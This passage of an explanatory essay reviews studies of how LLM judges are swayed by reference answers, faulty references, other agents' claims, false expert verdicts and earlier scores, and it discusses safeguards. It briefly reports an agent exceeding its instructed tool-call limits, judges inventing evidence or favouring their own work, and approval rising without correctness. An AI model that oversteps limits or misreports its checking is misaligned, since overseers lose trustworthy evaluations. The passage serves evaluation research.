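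The comparison also combines several changes. Agent-as-a-Verifier can run programs and inspect the finished files, whereas the scoring method can only read the record of what happened. That difference alone could explain six more successes. Measuring the barrier's effect would require showing the agent's account to the role that writes the requirements, changing nothing else, and seeing which requirements disappeared.

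## Judges given a reference answer, right or wrong

Unlike hiding part of a candidate, a reference answer can help a judge that doesn't know the answer, because the judge then only has to compare two answers. For example, a judge might have to check the 2023 lease expense of a company that leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 at the end of the first year and $9,000 at the end of the second. Without a reference, the judge has to know that the company can spread the cost of a low-value lease evenly. The total of $21,000 then comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months from April to December. With a reference answer of $7,875, the judge only has to see that a candidate's answer of $3,000 is different.

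Models given a reference answer can judge answers to questions they can't answer themselves. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reported that models that had answered a question wrongly still judged answers to it accurately once they had the reference. The small judges tested by Laddha and colleagues needed almost no reasoning when they had the true answer.

### Expert grades for 1,200 answers

The lease question comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much a reference answer improves a judge's agreement with human experts. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses.

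Three annotators graded each response and marked it wrong if any part of it was wrong. The team dropped the 14% of cases where the annotators reached no clear verdict. All the models except Gemma then served as judges. They could reason before each verdict, and the team used the majority verdict from five attempts.

Each judge graded the responses without a reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with the human-written solution. Krumdick and colleagues also recorded whether the judge had answered the question correctly when it was one of the six models being graded. The table gives Cohen's kappa for verdicts on single responses, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the experts:

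| Judge | Solved: no reference | Solved: own | Solved: human | Failed: no reference | Failed: own | Failed: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

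Without a human reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. Human references raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81 on the same responses, so the judges could evidently grade them once they had the answer. This suggests that the low figures were not simply due to the mix of correct and wrong responses, which affects kappa and contains fewer correct responses on harder questions.

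The questions that the judges had solved are better evidence about anchoring. The judges had already shown that they could find the answers, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for why human references still raised kappa by 0.12 to 0.23. Some of the gain may come from lucky first answers, and some from the detail in the human solutions, which show a judge every step that a strict grader would check. The rest could arise because a judge without a reference has nothing to compare the candidate answer with and is swayed by it.

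On single responses, self-reference made little difference, though it should have helped as much on the solved questions if a judge merely needed reminding of its own answer. When the judges had to choose between a correct response and a wrong one, self-reference made all five agree with the experts more often on the questions they had solved, with Phi-4's agreement rising from 0.67 to 0.88. On the questions they had failed, no judge improved, and GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off.

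A weak judge with good references can also beat a stronger judge without them. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 68%. But when grading single responses with human references, Qwen had a kappa of 0.54 on the questions it had solved and 0.56 on the others, while GPT-4o with its own references had 0.52 and 0.13. GPT-4o did better at choosing between two responses to questions it had solved, with a kappa of 0.86 using its own references, compared with 0.78 for Qwen using human ones.

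The experts also saw the human solutions when they graded. If a solution contained a mistake, or a question had a second defensible answer, the experts and the judge could make the same grading error, and the study would count it as agreement. The professionals tried to write questions with only one right answer, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Faulty references

A model can write the reference if a person checks it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across the five judges:

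| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified by experts | 0.61 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error for the top two rows overlap, so checking model-written answers may be nearly as good as writing references by hand, and it takes less work. But checking is only enough when the model's answer is right, and someone still has to find the answers to the hardest questions.

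The edited references kept the style of the originals but reached a different final answer, and they made judges reject many correct responses. Even when judges had solved the question and could have known that the reference was wrong, kappa fell from 0.56 without a reference to 0.22 with a wrong one. Some of the fall comes from judges simply following the reference, which should make them reject every correct answer and bring kappa close to zero. But the result shows that a reference can override a judge's knowledge, just as a candidate answer can.

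Faulty references are common enough to matter. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 default MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 wrote, either gave a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. Because some of the 15 had the right final answer, a judge that always followed the references would reject correct responses to fewer than 37.5% of the questions.

Judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than those of other models, whichever kind of reference they used. The gap was particularly large when the judge had no reference or one it had written itself. Self-preference and shared errors could both explain this. Human references narrowed the gap, and *Reference-Guided Verdict* found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers.

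### Generous judges and the position of the reference

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested what judges knew about a task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. Here too, across three languages, judges without a reference gave too much credit to incorrect answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. On a subset that people had also graded, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

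The 85% is a maximum, so the typical effect may be much smaller. Still, so many reversals suggest missing knowledge or anchoring, not just leniency. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similarly generous numerical ratings. Twelve judges rated single responses to 5,000 prompts without references. Their scores bunched near the top of the scale and varied when the same judge rated the same response again. Such scores make it hard to choose the best of several answers, as Zhou's experiment with 16 programs required.

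A judge might treat an instruction at the top of the prompt as more authoritative than a remark at the end, although the position of the reference should not matter. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) tests this by having a judge listen to a recording and choose a label for it. The prompt gives a wrong label as the reference, placed before the question, after it, in the system instruction that precedes the conversation, or in a hint within the grading criteria. The reference-follow rate (RF) is the share of these cases in which the judge repeats the wrong label.

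A judge could also pick the wrong label by chance. With K possible labels, the study takes the chance rate as 1/(K − 1) and corrects for it:

corrected rate = [RF − 1/(K − 1)] / [1 − 1/(K − 1)], or 0 if this is negative

Suppose a judge choosing among five labels repeats the wrong one 55% of the time. The corrected rate is (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.4. If that rate is 0.4 when the label comes before the question and 0.1 when the label comes after, position alone explains the difference, because the recording and the label are the same. The test would work equally well for judges of written answers.

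### Judges that reject the reference

A judge can also give a reference too little weight. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that many judges then marked answers by what they had learned in training. Take the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped one is Bing Russell. A model wrote one candidate sentence for each, and the judge graded both candidates against both references:

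| | Candidate: Shere Khan | Candidate: Bing Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Shere Khan | Should accept | Should reject |
| Reference: Bing Russell | Should reject | Should accept |

The team built such cases from four sets of factual questions, taking 1,000 questions from each of three sets and 452 from the fourth. In a *random swap*, another answer of the same type from the same set replaced the reference, so one person's name might replace another's. In a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer. Thirteen models judged the candidates using a standard grading prompt from OpenAI.

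After random swaps, the judges followed the new reference in these shares of cases on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, and SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | NQ-Open: accepts matching answer | NQ-Open: rejects original answer | SciQ: accepts matching answer | SciQ: rejects original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 92% | 14% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54% | 74% | 30% | 42% |
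| Qwen-3-30B | 51% | 89% | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98% | 84% | 94% | 75% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 96% | 71% | 93% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 93% | 99% | 92% |

GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the SciQ answers that matched the swapped reference. It also rejected most of the original correct answers, so it often accepted neither. The reasoning versions of Qwen nearly always accepted the answer that matched the swapped reference, but they rejected the correct one less often. On SciQ, the smaller one rejected only 24% of the correct answers after the swap.

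Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of language models as judges and note that larger models were not consistently better. But the results for GPT-5 weaken that conclusion. Random swaps lowered its overall accuracy by less than 3 points on each of the four sets, compared with 27 to 49 points for GPT-4o. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B also lost far less accuracy than the ordinary version. Reasoning may explain the difference, although the versions also differ in their training.

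Plausible swaps caused smaller drops than random ones. GPT-4o lost 13 points on NQ-Open and 22 on SciQ with plausible swaps, compared with 37 and 49 with random swaps. An absurd reference conflicts more strongly with what the judge learned in training, and perhaps looks more like a mistake in the data.

Other comparisons also suggest that the judge's own knowledge causes the loss. The loss nearly disappeared when the swapped reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, so the judges could follow the grading instructions. Judges failed more often when the swapped reference named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than when it named an obscure one. They also followed swapped references more often on questions about fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge is probably weaker.

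Not every judge was reliable, even with a correct reference. When given the original reference and a plausible wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B rejected the wrong answer only 64% of the time on NQ-Open and 47% on SciQ, while GPT-5 rejected it about 99% of the time on both. In one SciQ item about what Iceland is made up of, the reference answer is volcanoes and the candidate answer is glaciers. A small judge may find both acceptable and not compare them strictly.

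Lee and colleagues then tried to make GPT-4o follow the reference by changing the prompt. The figures below are its loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when a swapped reference replaced the original:

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37 | 13 | 49 | 22 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 23 | 11 | 34 | 20 |
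| Worked examples with swapped references | 33 | 16 | 49 | 27 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 40 | 8 | 66 | 18 |
| Majority of several reasoned verdicts | 43 | 7 | 65 | 12 |

The plain instruction to use only the reference helped most with random swaps, but a large loss remained. Worked examples did little. Reasoning before the verdict reduced the loss from plausible swaps but increased the loss from random swaps on three of the four sets. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the judge had relied on its own knowledge. For the *Jungle Book* question, the judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the candidate repeated it, so it marked the candidate incorrect.

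These remedies were tested only on GPT-4o, which was among the worst judges for this problem. GPT-5 did better with the standard prompt than GPT-4o did with almost any remedy, so choosing a different judge may help more than rewriting the prompt.

### When to overrule a reference

GPT-4o was right about Mowgli's enemy, but Lee and colleagues still count its verdict as an error because the judge was told to check whether the candidate matches the reference, not whether the reference is true. A judge has good reasons to follow that instruction. The reference may be newer than the judge's training, in which case a judge that trusted its own memory would reject the name of a recently elected president. Some benchmarks also deliberately use false answers to test whether a model can reason from a text that contradicts what it has learned.

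But some of MT-Bench's references are faulty, and a judge that always follows the reference will sometimes enforce a mistake. By the earlier calculation about authors and verifiers, a judge that is right 80% of the time should defer to a reference that is right 95% of the time. Counting all of MT-Bench's faulty references as wrong answers, only 25 of every 40 references are right. If errors are again spread over ten wrong values, the reference is then right in about 25% of disagreements and the judge in 61%, so the judge should keep its own answer.

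Judges don't reliably make this distinction. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges the edited references, some judges recognised the mistake and graded the response correctly. But most of the responses the judges accepted passed because the judge made a simple error, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed when they did not.

The two studies seem to disagree, since judges mostly followed wrong references in one and often ignored them in the other. The kind of mistake probably explains much of the difference. A reference that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is obviously wrong, whereas a changed figure in a long accounting solution is easy to miss. If so, judges tend to overrule a wrong reference when a person would also notice the mistake, and follow it when a person would probably miss it.

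Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples in which the reference contradicts their knowledge, so that they learn to treat it as authoritative. That would suit a benchmark with carefully checked answers, but on one with many faulty references, the judge would grade by more of the wrong answers. It seems safer to check separately whether the candidate matches the reference and whether the reference is right. One call, or a program where answers are short, can compare the candidate with the reference. Another can ask the judge to solve the problem itself and flag any reference it disagrees with for a person to check. The benchmark score then measures agreement with the references, and the benchmark's owners still find out about possible mistakes.

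### Tasks with many good answers

A reference is harder to use when it is only one of many good answers, as with news summaries, because a candidate can differ from it without being wrong. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in texts and varied only what the judges could see. Showing them the original article raised the share of their complaints that pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that improvement.

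The reference summary by itself did not help either. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. It was 0.552 with only the reference and 0.565 with neither the reference nor the article, equivalent to discriminations of about 10 and 13 points. A likely reason is that a good summary often includes a true detail that the reference omits, and a judge may mistake that detail for an error. In the same study, a reference did help on questions with a single answer.

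*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found a similar division with 14 small models designed to make quick decisions. With a reference, eleven of them scored between 90% and 93% on JudgeBench, statistically indistinguishable from the much larger Claude Opus. On RB2, where many items have no single checkable answer, eleven of the 14 were less accurate with a reference than with a checklist. On requests with precise instructions, one model, Kev-4B, was 28% accurate with a reference and 50% with a checklist. A request for exactly three sentences, for instance, has many good answers, and a checklist can test the number of sentences directly.

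References work better on open-ended tasks when the judge has two candidates to compare and clear instructions for using the reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested two such prompts. *RefEval* presents the reference as a successful answer and tells the judge to check facts against it, consider how closely each candidate matches it, and discourage material that goes beyond it. *RefMatch* asks which candidate is more similar to the reference. Neither prompt requires a candidate to match the reference, so an answer that differs from it can still win if the other candidate is worse.

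Eleven open models judged pairs of responses from five datasets with human preferences. The average shares of verdicts that agreed with people were:

| Prompt | Reference | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt (from the LLMBar benchmark) | None | 72.3% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference | Judge's own | 73.3% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference | GPT-4o's | 74.0% |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt | None | 73.7% |
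| RefMatch | GPT-4o's | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's | 79.1% |

Shi and colleagues report a gain of 6.8 points, from 72.3% to 79.1%, but part of it comes from a better prompt. The fairer comparison, with their own prompt without a reference, gives a gain of 5.4 points. For the small Llama-3-8B, the new prompt alone raised agreement from 60.1% to 72.3%, and adding the reference raised it to 77.5%. The strongest judge, Llama-3.1-70B, gained almost nothing from the reference, going from 85.6% to 85.9%.

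With RefEval, the judges also agreed with one another more often, 81.4% of the time instead of 76.6%. This is only partly reassuring, because judges given the same reference can all repeat its mistakes.

### Training with references

Shi and colleagues also used RefEval to train two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. First, DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions for about $40 in total. The small models learned to imitate these answers. Each then wrote five new answers to every instruction and judged all ten pairs with the reference answer provided. The best and worst answers for each instruction became a training pair for direct preference optimisation, the method Zhou used in the self-play experiment.

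The team measured the results on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then a separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

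Self-judging without a reference improved on imitation by 12 to 16 points, and adding references gained another 2 to 6. The smallest gain from references, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. Judging with references worked about as well as using ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained to score answers, and required no preference labels.

On both benchmarks, the scores come from a GPT-4 model that decides whether the trained model's answer is better than one by GPT-4. As in Zhou's experiment, approval from outside judges may have risen without the answers becoming more correct. References make that less likely because they give the judge more to go on than how persuasive an answer is, but only human grades or hidden answer keys could show whether they prevented it here.

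Weaker references still helped, though unevenly. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references for Llama, RefEval beat self-judging without a reference by only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but by 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Both trained models gained substantially from references on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, Llama's gain was considerable but Qwen's was smaller. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more extensive training before it can use a reference well on an open-ended task.

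## Earlier claims, verdicts and scores shown to the verifier

A verifier's prompt often contains more than the problem and the candidate answer. If the verifier is checking the price of a jacket, the prompt may also include another model's answer of 80 pounds, which is a proposed answer like the candidate. It may instead include an expert's approval of the solution, or a score of 2 out of 5 for an earlier version. These are judgments of an answer, not proposed answers. A verifier that follows them is deferring to a reviewer, which is a different problem from being misled by the candidate.

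### A wrong claim before or after the agent's own answer

*The Civilization Framework* tests whether a wrong claim influences an agent more when the agent sees it before forming its own answer. The agent, Claude Opus 5, researched 53 factual questions that it could not answer from memory. Each wrong claim was presented as another agent's conclusion and was a near miss, such as a publication date instead of the date of the event.

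With full checking, the agent could search the web, open pages and run code, using up to eight tool calls. With restricted checking, it could only search, up to three times. The study tested five conditions at both levels, except for the correct claim, which it tested only with restricted checking, for a total of nine combinations. Four repetitions of each question gave 1,908 trials, of which 1,902 were valid.

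| What the agent received | Full checking: correct | Full checking: adopted wrong claim | Restricted checking: correct | Restricted checking: adopted wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 97.6% | 0% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Wrong claim first | 95.3% | 4.2% (2.2–7.9) | 34.0% | 54.2% (47.5–60.8) |
| Wrong claim first, labelled unverified | 98.6% | 1.4% (0.5–4.1) | 33.5% | 49.5% (42.9–56.2) |
| Wrong claim after a sealed answer | 98.1% | 1.4% (0.5–4.1) | 37.8% | 31.6% (25.7–38.2) |
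| Correct claim first | – | – | 99.5% | – |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The zeros in the top row mean that the agent never arrived at the wrong value by itself.

The results agreed with both main hypotheses, which were registered before any data were collected. With restricted checking, the agent adopted early wrong claims 50 percentage points more often (95% interval 42 to 57). Under the same restriction, it also adopted early claims 23 points more often than late ones (13 to 32).

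A correct claim greatly improved accuracy, as predicted in one of the three secondary hypotheses. The other two were that the "unverified" label would reduce adoption of the claim, and that a late wrong claim would leave accuracy within 15 points of the level without a claim. Both held across all 53 questions, but neither held after excluding the 27 that the agent always got wrong with restricted checking and no claim.

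However, the experiment was officially inconclusive. The limits on tool calls were only instructions, and the agent exceeded them in 15.5% of trials, above the registered maximum of 5%. Under the study's rules, the hypothesis tests should therefore not have been run, so the paper reports them as exploratory. The overruns probably don't explain the effect of restricted checking, since the agent never opened a page or ran code in those trials. The effect of order is less certain because the prompts for early and late claims differed in length and wording.

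The wrong claims mostly replaced other wrong answers. With restricted checking, accuracy was about the same with an early wrong claim (34.0%) as without one (32.5%). The reported differences imply that the agent adopted the early claim about 81% of the time on the 27 questions it always got wrong alone, and 27% of the time on the other 26. The agent switched to the claim in 2 of the 68 cases where its sealed answer was correct, and in 64 of the 141 where its sealed answer was wrong.

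This looks more like an agent adopting a suggestion when it can't find an answer than one giving up a correct answer it already had. But seeing the wrong claim first also made the agent overconfident, raising its average stated confidence from 46 to 69 out of 100 without improving its accuracy.

None of the sealed answers matched the wrong claims, so a blind solver would have rejected them all. The agent adopted nearly a third of the wrong claims because it could revise its answer after sealing it.

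But with restricted checking, blind solving would have separated correct claims from wrong ones less well than reading the claim first. If we count a final answer that matches the claim as an acceptance, an agent that read the claim first accepted 99.5% of correct claims and 54.2% of wrong ones, a difference of 45 points. A blind solver would have accepted 32.5% of correct claims and no wrong ones, a difference of 32.5 points. With full checking, the blind solver's difference would have been nearly 98 points.

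### An expert's verdict given to judges with tools

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that can inspect the work for itself is hard to mislead, as it should be if restricted checking makes an agent suggestible. Four judges each decided whether another agent had completed its task. Depending on the task, they could read files, run code, query databases or search the web. Automatic checks or known outcomes showed whether the task had actually been completed.

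The judges assessed each item three times, and the team took the majority verdict. The team then repeated the process with one added statement in the prompt that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The table shows how often this overturned a correct verdict. The bottom two rows pool the reported counts.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
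|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| File management | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal tasks | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Software fixes | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| All tasks: correct verdicts overturned | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% |
| All tasks: wrong verdicts corrected | 65% | 33% | 46% | 42% |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 40%, which is close to the pooled figure for Opus 4.7, but several individual results are much higher. The highest, 77%, comes from only 47 verdicts.

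Brown and colleagues suggest that judges are harder to sway when a task is easier to verify, as with software fixes that come with tests. The results only partly support this. GPT-OSS-120B changed 36% of its correct verdicts on software fixes but only 6% on web research, and Opus 4.7 was about equally suggestible on all tasks except database changes. Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed its verdicts on software fixes, but it had written those fixes itself, so it may have favoured its own work.

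In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Sonnet 4.6 confirmed that all 200 were there and that the required fields were correct. It still judged that the agent had failed, writing that it was deferring to the expert.

A panel of three models compared the judges' work with and without the expert's verdict. It attributed most of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges to over-trust (75% for Opus and 67% for Sonnet 4.6). In these cases, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. The open models more often invented evidence or stopped checking too soon. The Claude judges also changed more correct verdicts when they took more steps, though this could be because difficult cases take longer.

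A confident expert's verdict is evidence, and the prompt gave the judges no reason to doubt it. The judges were also somewhat selective in following it, since all four changed their minds more often when they had been wrong than when right. But a judge that has counted 200 correct records has far better evidence than an unexplained opinion, so at least the cases of over-trust were unwarranted.

Whether a false verdict reports success or failure matters if the main concern is accepting bad work. Verifiers shown a false report of failure reversed between 21% and 61% of their correct acceptances, depending on the task. Those shown a false report of success reversed between 5% and 36% of their correct rejections. False reports of success were more damaging than false reports of failure only on software fixes.

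Brown and colleagues also tested different wordings on Sonnet 4.6, using a list of possible errors in failed work. Of the errors it had not already reported, Sonnet 4.6 added 46% to 65% when told that they were present and 22% to 24% when only told to check. In a separate comparison of sources, it added 80% when the claim came from a domain expert and 38% when it came from another language model. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work led the four judges to reverse an average of 11% of their correct verdicts, though some of those would probably have changed by chance.

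These results all concern the effect of an opinion about the candidate. The judge saw the same work with and without the expert's verdict, so the experiment can't show whether the work itself had already misled the judge.

### Other agents' answers

When several agents discuss a question, a judge may see both their final answer and the discussion that produced it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on the judge. An agent answered a question, read the views of six named people and answered again. The six views were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once with the views visible and once without.

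The discussion affected the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, an automatic classifier estimated the probability that each answer endorsed a particular wrong claim. The average was 14% with no other views, 9% when all six views were correct, and 33% when all six were wrong. Attributing the claims to named people lowered the quality of the answers more than repeating the same claims six times did.

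The effect of the visible discussion varied between judges. Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a rating depends on the quality of the answer, the judge's habits in using the scale, and a term γ × d for the discussion, where d is 1 if all six views are correct, 0 if they are split and −1 if they are all wrong. On TruthfulQA, γ was 0.64 for Mistral-7B, so it rated the same answers higher when the views were correct and lower when they were wrong. γ was close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B and negative for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini.

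These values show that the discussion changed the ratings, but not that the judges followed it, because the model does not account for whether the answer agrees with the six views. If all six people say that the jacket costs 80 pounds, a judge that follows them will raise its rating of a candidate answer of 80 and lower its rating of a candidate answer of 75. The average shift across both kinds of candidate could be positive, negative or zero, so Qwen2.5-7B could be strongly influenced and still have a γ near zero.

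Comparing ratings for answers that agree with the discussion and answers that disagree with it would be more informative. It still wouldn't separate anchoring on an answer from deference to people, because six named people who say 80 give the judge both an answer and a sign that others support it. Separating the two effects would require showing the judge the same answer with and without the names.

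### Earlier scores and labels

Systems that revise their work may also pass the score from one round to the judge in the next. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers) from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One prompt contained no history, and another described the text as a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score chosen at random from below the pass mark.

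The team made 192,000 calls and got 185,271 valid responses. The table compares the prompt that includes an earlier score with the one that includes no history. Cohen's d is the change in score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Judge | Change in score (95% interval) | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −0.44 | −22 points |
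| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −0.67 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −0.25 | −4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −0.71 | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −0.51 | −9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to 0.00) | −0.18 | −6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to 0.00) | −0.09 | 0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | −0.02 | +4 points |

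Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only just. The large number of calls makes the averages for these 20 texts precise, but it provides little evidence about other texts. The effect was weakest on code reviews.

The scores may have fallen because the verifier was shown an earlier score at all, whatever its value. On one creative text, GPT-4.1 gave 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also given an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted to being told that the text had failed before, unlike the people who watched Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, whose estimates followed the number. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, so the number sometimes matters too.

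An earlier score is an opinion of the text, and the judges could not have known that it was random. All the earlier scores were failing, so these results concern wrongful rejection. A high earlier score might lead to false acceptances, but Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test that.

Their second experiment is more relevant to anchoring on an answer. GPT-4.1 sorted 441 marketing messages into three classes (compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited), and people had supplied the correct labels. An earlier label is a proposed answer to the same question, so it is like a candidate answer given without reasoning.

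An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors with no history and 23.0% when told that this was a revision, but only 11.3% when shown the wrong label. The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly, so the team deliberately showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each. Its accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one. It adopted the wrong label for 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label.

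Those 17 cases are good evidence of anchoring, because GPT-4.1 had already answered each one correctly without the label. A few may be due to chance, since it made only one attempt without the label. Following the earlier labels was also somewhat reasonable, because without them GPT-4.1 was right on about 49% of all 441 messages, no more often than the older classifier.

### Warnings

An obvious remedy is to tell the verifier not to trust the earlier claim or verdict. The results are mixed.

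Kapetanovic and colleagues separately tested a warning to disregard earlier scores and an instruction to analyse the text step by step, using GPT-4.1 on a single summary. Neither reduced the effect of the earlier score, which lowered the model's rating by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with the step-by-step instruction.

The same warning did help on the marketing messages. With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label, and it switched to the wrong label on 7 of the 163 messages it had classified correctly without seeing that label. When it saw the wrong label, it corrected 22.5% of the older classifier's errors, twice as many as without the warning. Step-by-step analysis raised the correction rate to the same level, but accuracy on the 219 messages still fell from 68.0% to 62.6% when the wrong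 label was shown.

In *The Civilization Framework*, adding a label to treat the claim as an unverified hypothesis reduced the agent's adoption of the claim by only 5 points when checking was restricted. The true effect could be anywhere between a 14-point reduction and a 5-point increase.

I suspect warnings work best when the verifier has something better to rely on than the earlier judgment. GPT-4.1 could often classify a message correctly by reading it, but a summary has no single correct score, and an agent limited to a few searches often had no answer of its own. This would also explain why a warning worked fairly well for a judge with tools. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6, in one added line, that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should decide from the evidence. The share of correct verdicts that the false expert overturned fell from 18% to 5%.

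With the same line, the expert corrected 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. Brown and colleagues see this as a serious drawback, but correct verdicts were about three times as common as wrong ones. In 100 cases where the expert contradicts the judge, the line would prevent about ten harmful changes and four or five helpful ones.

Their other remedies were less effective at preventing harmful changes. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each requirement lowered harmful changes only from 18% to 16%, but lowered helpful ones from 30% to 19%. Written lessons drawn from the judge's past runs reduced harmful changes to 8%, but also reduced helpful ones to 13%. A second pass that looked for unsupported rejections left both rates nearly unchanged, at 16% and 29%.

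Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving earlier scores out of the prompt where possible. This removes their influence completely, but it also discards any useful warning they contain. A system could keep that information by recording the judge's verdict before revealing the earlier score, then sending disagreements to a person instead of letting the judge revise its verdict.

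## Proofs, where there is no short answer to compare

Blind solving and reference answers both rely on comparing answers, which is easy when the answers are 75 and 80. With a proof, the conclusion is usually part of the question. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. One correct proof writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, which add up to 2(a + b + 1). Another draws each number as pairs of dots with one left over, then pairs the two leftover dots. A third attempt gives the examples 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 and concludes that the sum is always even. A program that compared only conclusions would accept all three, even though two examples don't prove the general claim, while one that compared the arguments line by line would reject at least one of the correct proofs.

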